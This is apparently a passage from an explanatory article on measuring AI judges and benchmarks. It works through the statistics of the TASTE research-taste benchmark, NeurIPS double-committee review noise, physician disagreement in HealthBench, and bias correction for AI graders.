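Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterward, strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time, while agreement on less confident ones stayed near chance. Recordings of the discussions show why people had disagreed. In about a third of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, didn't know of earlier work or found the text confusing. In 44%, they had different expectations about what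 would work or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst 41%.

With only 92 pairs, all these figures are uncertain. The standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and almost all the models scored within that range. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would have about an even chance of reaching 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which is some evidence of real skill, but that change is small compared with the uncertainty.

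The gap between people and the best model is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 31 if the two figures are independent. The interval also assumes 92 independent pairs, but these involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. If this overlap halved the effective number of pairs, the interval would include zero. Baig and colleagues also report that the human figure ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which overlapping pairs they drop, and that one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. A model with good judgment but different tastes from that researcher would score low.

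Fable 5 did worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, models tended to reward the proposal that answered the question more directly, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding the question raised models' scores on these pairs by 17 points.

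Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

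### Two committees, the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured noise in its decisions by sending some submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), they disagreed on 23.0% of the papers they both reviewed.

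Because most papers are rejected, even committees that chose papers at random would often agree. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed on 35% fewer papers than that, which equals a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.31 for 2014. The 2014 disagreement rate is uncertain by almost 7 percentage points either way, so the experiments don't show whether decisions became more or less consistent as the conference grew.

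The noise mostly affects accepted papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the 2014 experiment and reports that the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. The 2021 figures imply the same, and also that each committee would have rejected about 85% of the papers the other rejected. An accepted paper therefore had a roughly even chance of being rejected by a different committee.

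A committee's decisions probably match the field's overall opinion better than they match another committee's decisions. If committees' underlying scores follow a bell curve, the 2021 results imply a correlation of about 0.55 between two committees. In that model, roughly 60% of the papers one committee accepts would also be accepted if many committees averaged their scores. Two committees agree less than this because each adds its own noise.

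### How well a judge can score when people disagree

Human disagreement limits how often any judge can match people's labels. As explained earlier, though, a judge that always picks the more popular option can match a random expert more often than two experts match each other. If two experts agree on a share A of all items, the best possible match with a single expert is between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

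The limit on a judge's score is between 75.6% and 86% for the Japanese physicians' 75.6%, and between 77% and 87% for the 77% in *TASTE*. The lower figure in each range applies if experts are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, and the higher figure applies if they are divided in the same proportion on every item. A judge that scored well above the range would probably have learned the habits of particular labelers or seen the labels.

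*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that the original grader scored only 0.709 because physicians disagree with each other in about 22.5% of cases. This probably explains part of the low score, but a grader that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other may still fall short of the highest score that this disagreement allows. To measure the gap, researchers would need labels from several physicians for each item, which would show how evenly physicians split on each one.

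If the items do have right answers, label errors also pull measured scores toward 50%. Suppose experts are right 87% of the time and make independent errors. Two of them would then agree 77% of the time, as in *TASTE*, and a perfect judge would score only 87%. Fable 5's measured score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of (0.60 + 0.87 − 1) / (2 × 0.87 − 1), or about 64%.

Comparing a grader with people can be unfair if they are scored against different standards. *JHealthBench-L* scores its graders against final labels that settle the physicians' disagreements, but its reference line is the agreement between two physicians, 0.756. Two physicians who are each right about 86% of the time agree with each other only about 76% of the time, while an equally accurate grader would match correct labels 86% of the time. A grader can therefore beat the reference line while being less accurate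 than either physician.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer human baseline, which compares each of three senior physicians with the shared judgment of the other two. A fourth physician decides when those two disagree. But one of the paper's rules is to accept the automatic grader if the grader's 95% interval includes the physicians' average score. A smaller test widens the interval, which makes a poor grader easier to accept. Requiring the bottom of the interval to exceed a preset minimum would avoid this.

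### Reporting a graded result

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct its results. With J as defined earlier,

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-positive rate) / J

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. To measure its errors, people label 100 other answers as right and 100 as wrong, and the judge passes 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. J is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and the corrected pass rate is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70, or about 71%.

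The correction barely changes the estimate, but it greatly increases the uncertainty. Without the correction, the 95% interval is 67% to 73%. Allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates widens the interval to about 64% to 79%. Having the judge grade 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would only narrow it from 8 points either way to 7. Having people check ten times as many answers would narrow it to less than 5.

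The formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers. Han and Kim found that judges can favor one company's systems, so evaluators who compare two systems need to measure the errors on each system's answers separately. The different offsets in HealthBench scores show that error rates can also depend on the kind of criterion.

An evaluator can also correct an AI judge's average score without estimating the two error rates. People score a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference (human score minus AI score) to the judge's average over all the answers. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, its pass rate is 3 points higher than the human pass rate, and it disagrees with people on 15% of the answers. The corrected pass rate is 67%, give or take 5.4 points. Using only the 200 human labels would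 give an uncertainty of 6.5 points, so adding the AI judge reduces the uncertainty about as much as 90 more human labels would.

Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that correcting a judge's bias can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. This limit matters most for the newest models, because a more accurate judge may not be available.

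A reader also needs to know which sources of variation an interval covers. An evaluator might report: "The system passed 67% of 500 questions (95% interval 61% to 73%), after correction with 200 human labels. Two experts agreed on 76% of those labels. The interval covers the choice of questions and the judge's measured errors, but not a change of judge." Without the last sentence, a reader could assume that another judge would give a similar score.

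### When nobody knows the right answer

The rate at which two committees disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate, but not a maximum. If every NeurIPS paper had a right decision, at least one committee was wrong whenever the two disagreed. With 23% disagreement, the committees were wrong about at least 11.5% of papers on average. Both could also have made the same mistake, such as undervaluing an unfashionable topic, which the experiment couldn't have detected. Committees that agreed more often because they relied on authors' reputations would look better on the same test.

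Human votes and expert preferences also don't show who is right when an AI judge disagrees with them. A judge scored on agreement with experts loses points whenever it is right and they are wrong.

Evaluations can sometimes use results instead of people's opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgment by how well the chosen experiments work out. But choosing experiments toward a measurable goal is a different task from judging whether a safety proposal is worth pursuing. Nobody learns how an unfunded proposal would have turned out, and research on the risks of future AI systems may have no measurable result for years.
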